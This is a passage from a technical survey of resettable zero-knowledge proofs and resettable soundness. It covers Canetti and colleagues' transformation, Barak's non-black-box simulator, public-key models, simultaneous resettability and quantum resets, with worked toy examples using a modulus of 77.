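The attacker now tries the division that worked before. Dividing 3 by 5 modulo 77 gives 16, but 16² leaves a remainder of 25 instead of 23, so 16 is not a square root of the public key. The division no longer gives s because the two answers use different values of r. Each of the four square roots of 23 is still consistent with what the attacker has seen. For the second session, the secrets 10, 32, 45 and 67 would correspond to r = 8, 41, 36 and 69, respectively.

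Sending C1 again doesn't help the attacker either. The card derives r = 5 again and sends 25. Because the commitment is binding, the attacker cannot open C1 to the challenge 1. If it opens C1 to the challenge 0, it gets the answer 5, which it already has. If it sends an invalid opening, the card stops.

The attacker could also make new commitments to the challenge 1 and hope that one of them leads to the first message 25. With a modulus as small as 77, this would happen about once in 15 attempts, and the attacker could then compute a square root of 23. With a modulus of the size used in practice, the chance is negligible.

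For the protocol to be a proof, the verifier's commitment must be perfectly hiding, so it can bind only efficient senders. This is enough because the resetting adversary is efficient.

### Which protocols the repair fits

Canetti and colleagues prove that derived randomness works for a class of protocols they call admissible. In these protocols, the verifier's first message settles all its later ones, except that the verifier can always abort. The definition has three conditions:

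1. The prover has two separate random strings. It uses r1 only for its opening message and r2 for everything after that.
2. Each verifier message has a main part and an authenticator. When the verifier opens a commitment, for example, the main part is the value and the authenticator is the information that proves it is the committed value. The prover uses the authenticator only to decide whether to continue. Its reply depends on r2 and the main parts.
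3. Once the verifier has sent its first message, no efficient algorithm that rewinds the verifier can obtain two different main parts for the same later message, both with valid authenticators, except with negligible probability.

The prover must send the first message because a perfectly hiding commitment takes at least two messages. As the receiver of the commitment, the prover sends a string that sets up the scheme, and the verifier uses that string to commit.

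Canetti and colleagues transform an admissible protocol by giving the prover a tape that contains r1 and the key of a pseudorandom function f. The prover computes its opening message from r1 as before. When the verifier's first message m arrives, the prover computes

r2 = f(x, r1, m),

where x is the statement, and then continues as the original prover would with that r2. It applies the function to the verifier's first message only, because the later ones cannot vary. Including x ensures that two statements on the same tape get unrelated random strings.

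### The proof, case by case

The proof shows that resets give an adversary nothing it could not get without them. For any adversary R that resets the transformed prover, the proof constructs an adversary W that attacks the original prover in overlapping sessions but without resets. W runs R as a black box, and W's output is indistinguishable from R's.

The proof starts by replacing the pseudorandom function with a truly random one. If R's output changed noticeably, R would provide an efficient test that distinguishes the two functions, and no such test exists. W then deals with each of R's messages as follows:

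- When R starts a session, W starts one with the original prover and passes on the prover's opening message.
- When R sends a first message that it has not used before, W forwards it to a session that is still waiting for one. It stores the reply, passes it on, and reserves that session for this first message.
- When R repeats a first message, W sends nothing to the prover and returns the stored reply. If W forwarded the message to another session, the prover there would have different random bits and would probably give a different reply.
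- When R sends a valid later message, W checks whether R has already reached this point with the same first message. If not, W forwards the message to the reserved session and stores the reply. Otherwise it returns the stored reply, which is still correct because, by condition 3, the main part of the message cannot have changed.
- When R sends an invalid later message, W writes the prover's abort notice itself and sends nothing. The reserved session stays open in case R returns with a valid message.

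The card with N = 77 shows how this works over four sessions:

| Session | R sends | R receives | What W does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1, then an invalid opening | 25, then an abort | Sends C1 in its own session A and writes the abort itself |
| 2 | C2, then a valid opening | 64, then 3 | Sends both messages in session B |
| 3 | C1, then a valid opening | 25, then 5 | Copies the 25 and sends the opening in session A |
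| 4 | C2, then a valid opening | 64, then 3 | Copies both replies |

W never rewinds the prover, but session A stays open while session B runs from start to finish, even though R ended each session before starting the next. The original protocol must therefore remain secure when sessions overlap.

The protocol must also stay zero-knowledge when r1 repeats, because resets do not change the prover's opening message. Canetti and colleagues handle this with a "hybrid model", in which the prover may reuse r1 across sessions but gets a new r2 each time. The plain colouring protocol fails this requirement. If its commitments take one message each, it is trivially admissible, because the verifier's only message is also its first, but all the prover's randomness is then in r1. An adversary in the hybrid model can therefore collect the whole colouring, one line at a time.

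In their errata, Canetti and colleagues acknowledge a small gap in this proof, which Lindell pointed out. Condition 3 concerns a verifier in a single ordinary session, but the proof needs it to hold under resets as well. They close the gap using the fact that the honest prover is efficient once it has the witness. An attacker trying to break the verifier's commitment could then run the prover on its own, so access to a resettable prover doesn't help it. The original 1999 version had larger errors, including a gap in the argument for witness indistinguishability, which they corrected in 2000.

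### Witness indistinguishability in five rounds

To apply the transformation, Canetti and colleagues need an admissible protocol that is safe in the hybrid model. They use a version of the colouring proof by Goldreich and Kahan in which the verifier asks all its questions at once. For a graph with n points and |E| lines, it runs as follows:

1. The prover sends the string that sets up the verifier's commitments.
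2. The verifier commits to n·|E| randomly chosen lines.
3. The prover makes n·|E| independently shuffled copies of its colouring and commits to every colour in every copy.
4. The verifier opens its commitments to the lines.
5. The prover checks the openings and reveals the colours at the ends of the first line in the first copy, the second line in the second copy, and so on.

Finally, the verifier checks the colours. For a graph with 100 points and 300 lines, the verifier commits to 30,000 lines and the prover to three million colours. The proof takes five messages instead of 30,000 repetitions of the basic protocol. Researchers call this a five-round protocol because they count each message in either direction as a round.

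This protocol is zero-knowledge in a single session, so it is also witness indistinguishable. A simulator can imitate the conversation without seeing a witness, whichever one the prover uses, so conversations with two different witnesses must look alike. As Kilian and colleagues note, witness indistinguishability also holds across overlapping sessions when the prover is efficient. Reusing r1 does no harm here because the set-up string only serves to make the verifier's commitments binding, for any polynomial number of commitments.

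The protocol therefore meets the requirements, and the transformation turns it into a resettable witness-indistinguishable proof for every problem in NP. The number of rounds is constant regardless of the size of the statement.

However, witness indistinguishability is a weak guarantee. If a statement has only one witness, a prover could reveal it without violating the definition, because there is no other witness to confuse it with.

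### Why aborts block the proof of zero-knowledge

Canetti and colleagues could not prove that the transformed five-round protocol is also resettable zero-knowledge, because the verifier can refuse to open its commitments.

If the verifier always opened them, its only real choice in each session would be its first message. Repeating an earlier message would produce the old transcript, and a new message would produce an independent proof. W could then finish each session before starting the next, and ordinary zero-knowledge protocols are secure in that setting. If the verifier can abort, however, it can abandon a session and complete it much later, as R did with C1.

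When there is only one session, the simulator has no colouring, so it commits to dummy colours and waits for the verifier to reveal its chosen lines. It then rewinds the verifier to just after the verifier committed to those lines, and sends new commitments with different colours at the two ends of each one.

Now suppose a resetting adversary sends C1, receives the colour commitments and aborts. The simulator has not learned the lines, and its dummy commitments are already part of the record. Fifty sessions later, the adversary sends C1 again. A real prover would repeat its earlier commitments, so the simulator has to repeat the dummies. This time the adversary opens C1, and the dummies do not fit the lines. The simulator has to go back to the first session, replace the dummies and redo everything that followed. The sessions in between may have the same problem, so the work can grow exponentially.

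A better analysis of the five-round protocol would probably not solve this. Canetti and colleagues expect that the protocol isn't even concurrent zero-knowledge. They cite Rosen's result that no problem outside BPP has an eight-round protocol that is concurrent zero-knowledge with a black-box simulator.

### How Richardson and Kilian's protocol fills the gap

For full zero-knowledge, Canetti and colleagues need to start from a protocol whose simulator can handle overlapping sessions. They adapt one by Richardson and Kilian, which gives the simulator many chances to rewind, only one of which has to succeed.

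The protocol has a preliminary stage that doesn't depend on the statement. The verifier first commits to k random k-bit strings v1, …, vk. Then, for each i from 1 to k, the prover commits to a random k-bit string pi, after which the verifier opens vi.

In the main stage, the prover gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that either the statement is true or pi = vi for some i. An honest prover uses its real witness. A cheating prover needs a match, but it must commit to each pi before it sees vi, so its chance of getting one is at most k/2^k. For k = 128, this bound is 1 in 2^121.

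The simulator can get a match by rewinding the verifier. After the verifier has opened some vi, the simulator takes it back to the start of that exchange and commits to vi itself. It can then use the match as the witness in the main stage. Because that proof is witness indistinguishable, the verifier cannot tell that the simulator used the match instead of a real witness. If the adversary has started other sessions in the middle of one exchange, the simulator can try another exchange.

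The original version of this protocol is not admissible, because the verifier chooses its questions for the main stage only when that stage begins. Canetti and colleagues have the verifier commit to those questions at the start, alongside the commitments to v1, …, vk. Neither party yet knows which graph the main stage will use, since it depends on messages from the preliminary stage, but both know an upper limit on its size. The verifier therefore commits to random pairs of points, and the prover treats any pair not joined by a line as if it were some fixed line.

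This makes each question less likely to catch a cheat, so the protocol uses n³ questions instead of n·|E|, where n is now the number of points in the main stage's graph. The chance of missing a bad line is then at most (1 − 1/n²)^(n³), which is less than e^(−n).

After these changes, the verifier's first message determines all its later ones, and the protocol is zero-knowledge in the hybrid model. The transformation then produces a resettable zero-knowledge proof for every problem in NP. It needs a perfectly hiding two-message commitment scheme, which exists if the discrete logarithm problem is hard.

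The proof takes many rounds. Kilian and colleagues give the number as k^Θ(1), which grows like a fixed power of k. They improved the underlying protocol and report that applying the same transformation to it reduces the number to roughly log² k, close to the lower limit of roughly log k for black-box simulators.

### Fewer rounds with registered keys

Canetti and colleagues achieve a constant number of rounds in a public-key model, where each verifier places a public key in a file before any proof begins. Nobody has to check the keys, and an adversary may register as many as it can write down in polynomial time, including meaningless ones. Provers don't need keys, so the model suits a system with many cheap smart cards as provers and a few card readers as verifiers.

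A verifier's key sets up a commitment scheme with a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder open a commitment to any value. The protocol adapts the five-round colouring proof:

1. The verifier names its registered key and proves that it knows the trapdoor.
2. The verifier commits to its lines.
3. The prover commits to shuffled colourings under the verifier's key.
4. The verifier opens its lines, and the prover opens the colours at their ends.

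The prover derives all its random bits from the conversation, including its challenges in the verifier's proof of knowledge. The simulator rewinds the verifier during that proof and extracts the trapdoor. It can then commit to dummy colours and open the commitments to whatever colours it needs, in every session that uses the same key.

An adversary can still abort and return later, which forces the simulator back to an earlier session. But the simulator needs to extract only one trapdoor per key, and the number of keys is fixed before the proofs begin, which prevents the exponential growth.

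Verifiers who want to join later could register a new key and wait before using it. Canetti and colleagues suggest waiting a couple of days if every session ends within a couple of hours.

This approach has two drawbacks. A prover with unlimited computing power could work out the trapdoor from the public key, so the protocol is only an argument. The protocol also needs a stronger assumption about discrete logarithms, namely that for some fixed ε > 0, solving a problem of length n takes more than about 2^(n^ε) steps.

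The stronger assumption lets the designers use two levels of security. The prover's commitments use a security parameter K and withstand attacks of about 2^(K^ε) steps. The verifier's commitments use the smaller parameter k = K^(ε/2), so anyone can break them in about 2^k steps. If seeing the verifier's lines helped a cheating prover open its colours in two ways, an attacker could break the verifier's weaker commitments by brute force and use the result against the prover's stronger ones. The whole attack would take far fewer than 2^(K^ε) steps, which contradicts the assumption.

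The proof works for large enough parameters, but the two levels must be far apart. If ε were 1/2, a level of k = 100 would require K = 100 million. Barak and colleagues later replaced the stronger assumption with the existence of collision-free hash functions, which produce short outputs and for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Their simulator has to use the adversary's code.

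### What a cheating prover can learn from the key

A verifier with a private key has a secret that a cheating prover may learn about in one session and use in the next. Micali and Reyzin, in *Soundness in the Public-Key Model*, therefore distinguish four levels of soundness, according to what the cheating prover may do:

| Soundness | What the cheating prover may do |
|---|---|
| One-time | Run one session for each statement |
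| Sequential | Run many sessions, one after another |
| Concurrent | Run many overlapping sessions |
| Resettable | Reset the verifier and reuse its random tape |

They show that the levels differ by deliberately weakening protocols. In one example, the verifier's private key includes the key of a pseudorandom function F. Before the normal protocol starts, the prover sends a guess for F(x), where x is the statement. If the guess is right, the verifier accepts at once. Otherwise, it reveals F(x) and the protocol continues. A cheating prover with only one attempt at each statement would have to guess F(x), but with a second attempt at the same statement it can send the value revealed in the first.

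According to Micali and Reyzin, the public-key protocol of Canetti and colleagues is sequentially sound but probably not concurrently sound. They also prove that any concurrently sound zero-knowledge protocol in the public-key model needs at least four rounds if it has a black-box simulator and covers a problem outside BPP.

*Min-Round Resettable Zero-Knowledge In The Public-Key Model* (Micali and Reyzin, 2001) achieves resettable zero-knowledge in three rounds by limiting how often a verifier may use its key. The verifier fixes a maximum number of uses U in advance, keeps a counter, and refuses further sessions once the counter reaches U. The prover can still be a resettable card with no memory, because only the verifier has to count.

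The length of the public key does not depend on U, and the resources each session needs grow only with log U. But generating the key takes time proportional to U, so a key for a million uses takes about a thousand times as long to generate as one for a thousand. The protocol is concurrently sound but not resettably sound. A protocol with a black-box simulator needs at least three rounds, with or without a counter.

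### Current round counts

Micali and Reyzin originally claimed a four-round resettable zero-knowledge argument with sequential soundness and no counter, but they have since retracted that theorem as "not known to be true". In *Constant-Round Resettable Zero Knowledge with Concurrent Soundness in the Bare Public-Key Model*, Di Crescenzo, Persiano and Visconti (2004) claimed four rounds with concurrent soundness, also without a counter.

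In *On Round-Optimal Zero Knowledge in the Bare Public-Key Model* (2012), Scafuro and Visconti then found subtle problems in earlier proofs of concurrent and resettable zero-knowledge in that model. They proposed a four-round protocol with concurrent soundness, which Micali and Reyzin cite in their retraction. That protocol is a safer basis for the four-round figure than the earlier proofs.

The table below gives the main results for all problems in NP. "Subexponential" means the assumption must hold even against attackers that run for about 2^(n^ε) steps.

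| Result | Registered keys | Rounds | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable witness-indistinguishable proof (Canetti and colleagues) | No | 5 | Discrete logarithms are hard |
| Resettable zero-knowledge proof (Canetti and colleagues) | No | A fixed power of k | Discrete logarithms are hard |
| Resettable zero-knowledge proof (Kilian and colleagues) | No | About log² k | Collision-resistant hashing |
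| Resettable zero-knowledge argument, sequentially sound (Canetti and colleagues) | Yes | 8 as published, 5 after simple changes | Discrete logarithms are hard (subexponential) |
| Resettable zero-knowledge argument (Barak and colleagues) | Yes | Constant | Collision-free hashing |
| Resettable zero-knowledge argument, concurrently sound (Di Crescenzo and colleagues) | Yes | 4 (claimed) | Public-key encryption with subexponential security; one-to-one one-way functions |
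| Resettable zero-knowledge argument, concurrently sound (Micali and Reyzin) | Yes, with limited use | 3 | Collision-resistant hashing; discrete logarithms and factoring are hard (subexponential) |
| Argument that withstands resets of either party (Deng and colleagues) | Yes | Constant | Trapdoor permutations; collision-resistant hashing |

Constant-round resettable zero-knowledge arguments also exist without registered keys, but the known constructions need much stronger assumptions. Their simulators use the adversary's code, so the lower limit for black-box simulators does not apply. The constructions rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was scrambled. When the constructions were published, researchers did not yet know whether more standard assumptions would be enough.

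## When the verifier can be reset

A prover that derives its random bits from the conversation stays safe however often an opponent resets it. The verifier can be reset too. Bitansky and colleagues mention verifiers that run on smart cards or virtual machines, which an opponent may be able to return to an earlier state. Most of the verifiers described so far have no secret to lose, but a reset can make them accept a false statement.

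### How a cheating prover prepares for the question

A verifier catches a cheating prover because the prover cannot predict its questions. If the verifier reads its questions from a fixed random tape, the prover can predict them after a reset.

Take the square-root protocol with N = 77, and suppose a prover falsely claims that u = 2 has a square root modulo 77. It can cheat as follows:

1. The prover sends y = 25, and the verifier reads the challenge 1 from its tape. The prover would need a square root of 50, which does not exist, so this session fails.
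2. The prover resets the verifier. It now knows that the challenge will be 1, so it picks its answer first, say a = 9.
3. It divides 9² by 2 modulo 77 to find the first message that fits this answer. Since 81 leaves a remainder of 4, the result is y = 2.
4. It sends 2, receives the challenge 1 again and answers 9. The verifier accepts, because 9² and 2 × 2 both leave a remainder of 4.

Repeating the round 20 times does not stop this prover. Every failed session reveals at least one more challenge, so the prover needs at most 20 resets. Without resets, its chance of success would be about one in a million.

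Barak and colleagues define security against this attack by swapping the roles of prover and verifier in the definition for provers. The verifier's random tapes stay fixed, and the cheating prover chooses a statement and one of these tapes for each session. The protocol has resettable soundness if the probability that the verifier accepts a false statement in any session is negligible. An honest proof of a true statement must still succeed, even if an attacker chose the statement after many sessions on the same tape.

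This definition is too strong for proofs, which must be sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier's tape has a fixed length, but the number of sessions has no fixed limit, so such a prover can eventually learn almost everything the tape determines. For example, if the verifier computes its questions from a 128-bit key, the prover can test all 2^128 keys against the questions it has already seen and predict the rest.

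Barak and colleagues prove that resettably sound zero-knowledge proofs exist only for problems in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. This class is unlikely to include all of NP, so the useful protocols are arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

### Questions computed from the conversation

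Barak and colleagues repair the verifier in much the same way as the prover. The verifier computes each question by applying a pseudorandom function to the conversation so far, so a cheating prover that changes a message after a reset gets a new question that it could not have predicted.

In the example above, the verifier would answer y = 2 with a new pseudorandom bit instead of the old challenge. Half the time this bit is 0, and the prover then needs a square root of 2, which does not exist. But the prover can reset the verifier and try another first message, so it succeeds after two attempts on average.

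The questions therefore have to be long. Suppose the parties run 20 copies of the round in parallel. The prover sends 20 first messages together, and the verifier replies with 20 challenge bits. For any choice of first messages, a prover trying to prove a false statement can answer at most one of the 2^20 possible combinations of bits, so it needs about a million attempts on average. With 128 copies, the attack is infeasible.

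Zero-knowledge survives this change automatically. The definition already covers every efficient verifier, and the prover's program stays the same.

Barak and colleagues prove that the repair works for protocols that meet three conditions. The protocol must be public-coin, meaning that the verifier sends only random bits and keeps none secret. It must have a constant number of rounds. It must also be an argument of knowledge, a proof of knowledge that only needs to withstand efficient provers.

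### Why the number of rounds must stay constant

Suppose the parties run the 20 rounds one after another and the verifier derives each challenge bit from the conversation. The prover prepares for one of the two challenges in the first round. If it gets the other one, it resets the verifier and tries a different first message. Once it has passed the first round, it can return to that point after any reset by repeating the same messages, and then work on the second round the same way. Each round takes one failed attempt on average, so the whole proof takes about 20 resets.

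The prover still has only about a one in a million chance of passing all 20 rounds on its first try. Resets help because they let the prover get past the rounds one at a time instead of all 20 in a single attempt.

The proof of the repair is a reduction that turns a successful resetting prover into a prover who cheats without resets. Suppose the resetting prover sends m messages in total and makes the verifier accept a false statement with probability ε. Let c be the number of questions in one session. The new prover has a single session with the original verifier and works as follows:

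1. It picks c numbers between 1 and m at random. These are its guesses for which messages will form the accepting session.
2. It runs the resetting prover and plays the verifier's part. When a conversation takes a new turn, it makes up a random question, and when the resetting prover repeats an earlier beginning, it repeats the earlier question.
3. When the resetting prover sends one of the c chosen messages for the first time, the new prover forwards it to the real verifier and passes the real question back.

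The resetting prover cannot distinguish the real questions from the others, because they are all random. If the accepting session repeats messages from earlier sessions, the guesses must point to the first time each message appeared. When the guesses are right, the accepting session is the one with the real verifier. The new prover therefore succeeds with probability at least ε/m^c.

If the resetting prover sends 1,000 messages and each session has two questions, the chance that the guesses are right is at least one in a million. This is small but not negligible, because m² is polynomial. If ε were not negligible, the new prover would therefore break the soundness of the original protocol, which was assumed to be sound. With 20 questions, the chance might be only one in 10^60. When the number of questions grows with the length of the input, m^c grows faster than any polynomial, and the argument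 no longer gives a contradiction.

The reduction also needs public coins. If the verifier keeps some of its random bits secret, its messages may depend on them. The new prover would then have to make up later verifier messages consistent with the earlier ones without knowing those bits, which may be computationally hard. Three-message protocols avoid this problem because the verifier sends only one message. Bitansky and colleagues describe the repair for these protocols, in which the verifier derives all its random bits from the prover's first message and then runs its normal program.

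The third condition, that the protocol is an argument of knowledge, matters because the attacker can choose its statements during the attack. The reduction above assumes truly random questions, so the proof must also show that replacing them with pseudorandom ones makes no difference. Normally, if the replacement helped the attacker, its success would distinguish the pseudorandom function from a truly random one. But an efficient test may not detect that the verifier has accepted a false statement. Barak and colleagues solve this by extracting a witness for every accepted statement. With truly random questions, the extraction almost always works. If it failed noticeably more often with pseudorandom questions, the failures would distinguish the two functions.

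Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2013), in *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*, describe a result by Pass, Tseng and Wikström that shows how to make public-coin protocols with any number of rounds resettably sound. The method is to run enough copies in parallel and derive the verifier's questions from the conversation. This works when the statement is fixed in advance. If the protocol is also an argument of knowledge, the method also works when the attacker chooses the statements.

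### A black-box simulator is a resetting prover

The repaired verifier makes zero-knowledge harder to achieve. The cheating prover in the first example worked backwards from a known challenge, as the protocol's simulator does. An ordinary prover cannot rewind the verifier as the simulator does, but a resetting prover can.

Barak and colleagues formalize this observation, proving that only problems in BPP, which the verifier can decide alone, have resettably sound arguments with a black-box simulator. A resetting prover can run the whole simulator against the real verifier. It answers each of the simulator's queries by starting a new session with the verifier, replaying the messages in the query and returning the verifier's reply.

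For a true statement, the simulator almost always produces a conversation that the verifier accepts. For a false statement, there are two possibilities:

- **The verifier still accepts with noticeable probability.** The resetting prover can then use the simulator to prove false statements, so the protocol is not resettably sound.
- **The verifier almost never accepts.** Anyone can then decide whether a statement is true by running the simulator with an honest verifier and checking whether the verifier accepts. The problem is in BPP, and nobody needs a prover.

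Registered public keys do not help either. According to Barak and colleagues, Reyzin independently proved the theorem for that setting.

The theorem also explains why the repair was useless at first. Goldreich and Krawczyk had already proved that constant-round public-coin arguments with black-box simulators exist only for problems in BPP. When that theorem appeared, nobody knew of another kind of simulator, so the repair could not be applied to any useful zero-knowledge protocol.

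### Barak's simulator and the verifier's code

*How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier* (Barak, 2008) describes the first simulators that use the adversary's code. Barak published the result in 2001, and the 2008 text is a later version. A program is a finite string of symbols, as Barak notes in his thesis, *Non-Black-Box Techniques In Cryptography*, so a simulator that has the verifier's program can commit to it like any other string.

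In outline, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier chooses a hash function, which compresses long strings into short ones, and sends its description.
2. The prover sends a commitment. An honest prover commits to zeros.
3. The verifier sends a random string r of n bits.
4. The prover gives a witness-indistinguishable argument that either the statement is true, or the commitment contains the hash of a program that outputs r when it receives that commitment as input.

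An honest prover uses its real witness in step 4. The simulator has no witness for the statement, but it has the verifier's program, so it commits to the hash of that program in step 2. The verifier then sends r, which is its program's output in response to the commitment. The second half of the claim in step 4 is therefore true, with the program as its witness. The simulator doesn't need to understand the program or rewind the verifier. Because the final argument is witness indistinguishable, the verifier cannot tell which half the simulator used.

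A cheating prover has to choose a program before it sees r. Whichever program it chooses, the output in response to the commitment matches r, a random 128-bit string, with probability 1 in 2^128. The hash function must be collision-free so that the prover cannot switch afterwards to a second program with the same hash.

The hash is necessary because the verifier's program may be longer than any limit the protocol could set in advance. For the same reason, step 4 needs an argument that stays short even when the program runs for a long time.

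If the verifier reads r from a fixed tape, a resetting prover can still break this protocol. It learns r in one session, resets the verifier, and commits to a program that always prints r. The repair prevents this by making r depend on the commitment. A new commitment produces a new r, so the program that prints the old one is useless.

To predict r for every commitment, the prover would need a program that computes the verifier's pseudorandom function, which requires the key. The simulator has the key because it is part of the verifier's code, but the prover only has black-box access to the verifier. A prover that could copy the verifier's memory would also have the key and could prove false statements.

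Barak and colleagues apply their repair to Barak's protocol and obtain a constant-round, resettably sound zero-knowledge argument for every problem in NP, assuming that collision-free hash functions exist. *Non-Black-Box Simulation from One-Way Functions And Applications to Resettable Security* (Chung, Pass and Seth, 2013) weakens the assumption to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is the weakest possible assumption for problems that are hard on average, because zero-knowledge arguments for those problems require one-way functions. Later protocols need only four rounds under the same assumption.

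### Extracting a witness from the prover's code

Access to code also allows a proof of knowledge to survive resets of the prover. No useful protocol can do this under the standard definition, because a resetting verifier can do everything that a black-box extractor can, including extracting the witness. Barak and colleagues use a relaxed definition by Feige and Shamir, in which the extractor receives the prover's program and must output a witness with almost the same probability that the prover has of convincing the verifier.

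Barak and colleagues start from the kind of protocol in which the verifier commits to its questions first, which normally stops the extractor as well as the thief. In their version, the verifier later states its questions and gives a zero-knowledge argument that they are the ones it committed to, instead of opening the commitment.

The two parties swap roles in this inner argument, so the main verifier proves a statement and the main prover checks it. Since the attacker can reset the main prover, the inner argument must be resettably sound. Barak and colleagues use the resettably sound argument from their own construction.

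The card with N = 77 and the secret 10 shows why the extractor succeeds where the thief fails. The card derives its random number from the verifier's commitment, so it uses r = 5 whenever it receives the same commitment:

| | Extractor with the card's program | Thief with the sealed card |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to | Challenge 0 | Challenge 0 |
| Receives | 25 | 25 |
| States the challenge 0 | Proves it honestly and receives 5 | Proves it honestly and receives 5 |
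| Rewinds and states the challenge 1 | Simulates the inner argument using the card's code and receives 50 | Cannot give a convincing argument, so the card stops |

The extractor divides 50 by 5 to obtain the secret. The claim that the commitment contains the challenge 1 is false, but the simulator for the inner argument can make the claim convincing because the simulator has the code of the party that checks the argument. The thief can reset the card any number of times, but resettable soundness ensures that resets don't help the thief prove the false claim.

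The purpose of this extractor is to show that a prover who convinces the verifier must have the witness. Nobody has to run it in practice, so it can use the prover's program.

In this way, Barak and colleagues obtain a constant-round argument of knowledge that stays witness indistinguishable when the attacker resets the prover. Their protocol for full resettable zero-knowledge needs more rounds, and the number grows like a power of the logarithm of the security parameter. Their constant-round protocol for registered keys is also an argument of knowledge. All three results assume collision-free hash functions.

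### Protecting both sides at once

Each of these protocols protects only one party against resets, but both parties need protection if an attacker can reset every device in a system. In 2001, Barak and colleagues left open whether any problem outside BPP has an argument that is both resettably sound and resettable zero-knowledge, but they conjectured that every problem in NP has one.

Barak and colleagues could already protect witness-indistinguishable proofs against resets of either party. They could do this with a ZAP, a two-message witness-indistinguishable proof introduced by Dwork and Naor. The verifier sends random bits and the prover replies with the proof. Resetting the verifier doesn't help a cheating prover, because even in a normal session the prover sees all the verifier's random bits before it sends anything. The prover can derive its own random bits from the verifier's message,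 which protects it from resets too. Barak and colleagues admitted that this was not very strong evidence for their conjecture, since zero-knowledge is a much stronger guarantee than witness indistinguishability.

The two kinds of protection are hard to combine because they need different simulators. Resettable soundness rules out a black-box simulator, so the simulator has to use the verifier's code. Resettable zero-knowledge requires a simulator that can handle overlapping sessions, usually by nesting rewinds inside other rewinds. Combining the earlier code-based techniques with nested rewinding made the simulator's running time grow exponentially.

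Deng, Goyal and Sahai (2009) proved the conjecture in *Resolving the Simultaneous Resettability Conjecture and a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Strategy* by combining the two techniques without this growth. As Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues describe it, the construction first builds a resettably sound argument that satisfies a relaxed form of concurrent zero-knowledge, then converts it into an argument that withstands resets of both parties.

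The protocol relied on collision-resistant hash functions, one-to-one one-way functions and ZAPs. Other researchers soon removed the need for the first two, but still used ZAPs. Known constructions of ZAPs need either trapdoor permutations, which are functions that only someone with a secret can invert, or particular number-theoretic assumptions.

Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues removed the need for ZAPs and based the whole construction on one-way functions. Their method turns impossibility theorems about black-box simulators into protocols. Such a theorem typically gives a schedule of overlapping sessions in which no simulator can succeed by rewinding the verifier unless the problem is easy. A resetting prover has the same powers as that simulator, so it should fail under the same schedule.

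Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues explain that a theorem by Kilian, Petrank and Rackoff about four-round protocols also provides a way to build protocols that remain sound when the prover can reset the verifier. The parties run many copies of a four-round protocol about the same statement, nested according to a fixed schedule, and the verifier derives its random bits from the conversation. At least one copy then remains sound, which is enough because a cheating prover has to pass all of them. The schedule also preserves witness indistinguishability, even when the prover is reset.

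No suitable four-round protocol based only on one-way functions was known, so the construction uses a later theorem that covers protocols with more rounds. The parties run many copies in parallel, and in each round the verifier of each copy may stop at random and accept. The verifier decides whether to stop by applying a pseudorandom function to the conversation. With the right stopping probabilities, the combined protocol stays sound as long as the number of resets is limited, even though accepting early seems to help a cheating prover. A schedule of overlapping copies then removes this limit for all efficient provers.

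The resulting witness-indistinguishable argument withstands resets of both parties. Its number of rounds must grow with the security parameter k, but can grow arbitrarily slowly. Replacing the ZAPs in the construction of Deng, Goyal and Sahai with this argument gives a zero-knowledge argument with the same protection. The zero-knowledge argument needs many more rounds, on the order of k^ε for any fixed ε > 0.

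### Resets by a quantum attacker

Bitansky and colleagues study a quantum attack in which each of the cheating prover's queries can combine many conversations in superposition, while the verifier is an ordinary program with a fixed tape. They also consider a weaker model, in which the attacker has a quantum computer but each query contains only one conversation. Security in the weaker model may be enough if the verifier's hardware can force every query into that form, but it offers no guarantee if the hardware cannot.

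The barrier for black-box simulators also applies in the quantum setting. A quantum prover that can reset the verifier can run a quantum black-box simulator, so resettably sound arguments with such simulators exist only for problems in BQP, the class of decision problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently.

The proof of the repair does not carry over so easily, because the reduction has to guess which messages form the accepting session and forward them to the real verifier. This creates three problems:

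- A single query may contain more conversations than the reduction could ever list.
- The reduction cannot look at a query without measuring it, which changes the prover's state and may spoil the attack.
- The message it forwards may appear in every query, including the ones it has already answered.

Bitansky and colleagues overcome these problems with techniques that Don, Fehr, Majenz and Schaffner developed for a related problem in digital signatures. The reduction measures one query chosen at random, sends the resulting message to the real verifier, and from then on gives the verifier's reply wherever that message appears. This works because the prover can learn the verifier's reply to a message only if the message makes up a noticeable part of some query. Measuring that query is likely to find the message without disturbing the prover too much. If the reduction picks the first query in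 which the message is prominent, the answers to earlier queries hardly matter.

This proof shows that the repair works against quantum resets for three-message protocols and for constant-round public-coin protocols. Together with the barrier, this means that only problems in BQP can have a protocol of either kind with both a quantum black-box simulator and a negligible soundness error.

A zero-knowledge protocol that withstands quantum resets therefore needs a simulator that uses the verifier's code. In 2021, nobody had a version of Barak's constant-round public-coin protocol that was secure against quantum attackers, so Bitansky and colleagues adapted a different protocol. The result is a resettably sound zero-knowledge argument for every problem in NP. It assumes that the learning with errors problem is hard for quantum computers and that quantum fully homomorphic encryption exists. Such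 encryption allows quantum computation on data while it stays encrypted.

Simulators face a related difficulty when the dishonest verifier is a quantum computer, because extracting information from it can irreversibly change its state. *Post-Quantum Zero Knowledge, Revisited* (Lombardi, Ma and Spooner, 2021) shows how to rewind a quantum adversary and extract information without disturbing its internal state.

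Resettable soundness also limits how well anyone can hide a program's workings. Virtual black-box obfuscation would scramble a program so thoroughly that having its code would be no more useful than querying it. A resettably sound verifier is a natural example of a program that can't be obfuscated this way. Someone who can only query it can't make it accept a false statement, but someone with its code can do so by running the simulator. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because the simulator works with any program that behaves like the verifier. Bitansky and colleagues extend the argument to obfuscators that output a quantum state instead of an ordinary program. If one-way functions that resist quantum attacks exist, and there is a zero-knowledge argument for NP that withstands quantum resets, then no such obfuscator can work for every program.

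## Identification, signatures and encryption under reset

A smart card that opens a door only has to ensure that a thief who has experimented with it cannot later pass as its owner. This goal is weaker than zero knowledge, and Bellare and colleagues showed that protocols for it can be much simpler, even when the thief can reset the card.

### Before or during the impersonation

In an identification protocol, Alice holds a secret key and Bob holds the matching public key. An impersonator wins if Bob accepts her as Alice. Bellare and colleagues define two settings, which differ in when the impersonator has access to Alice.

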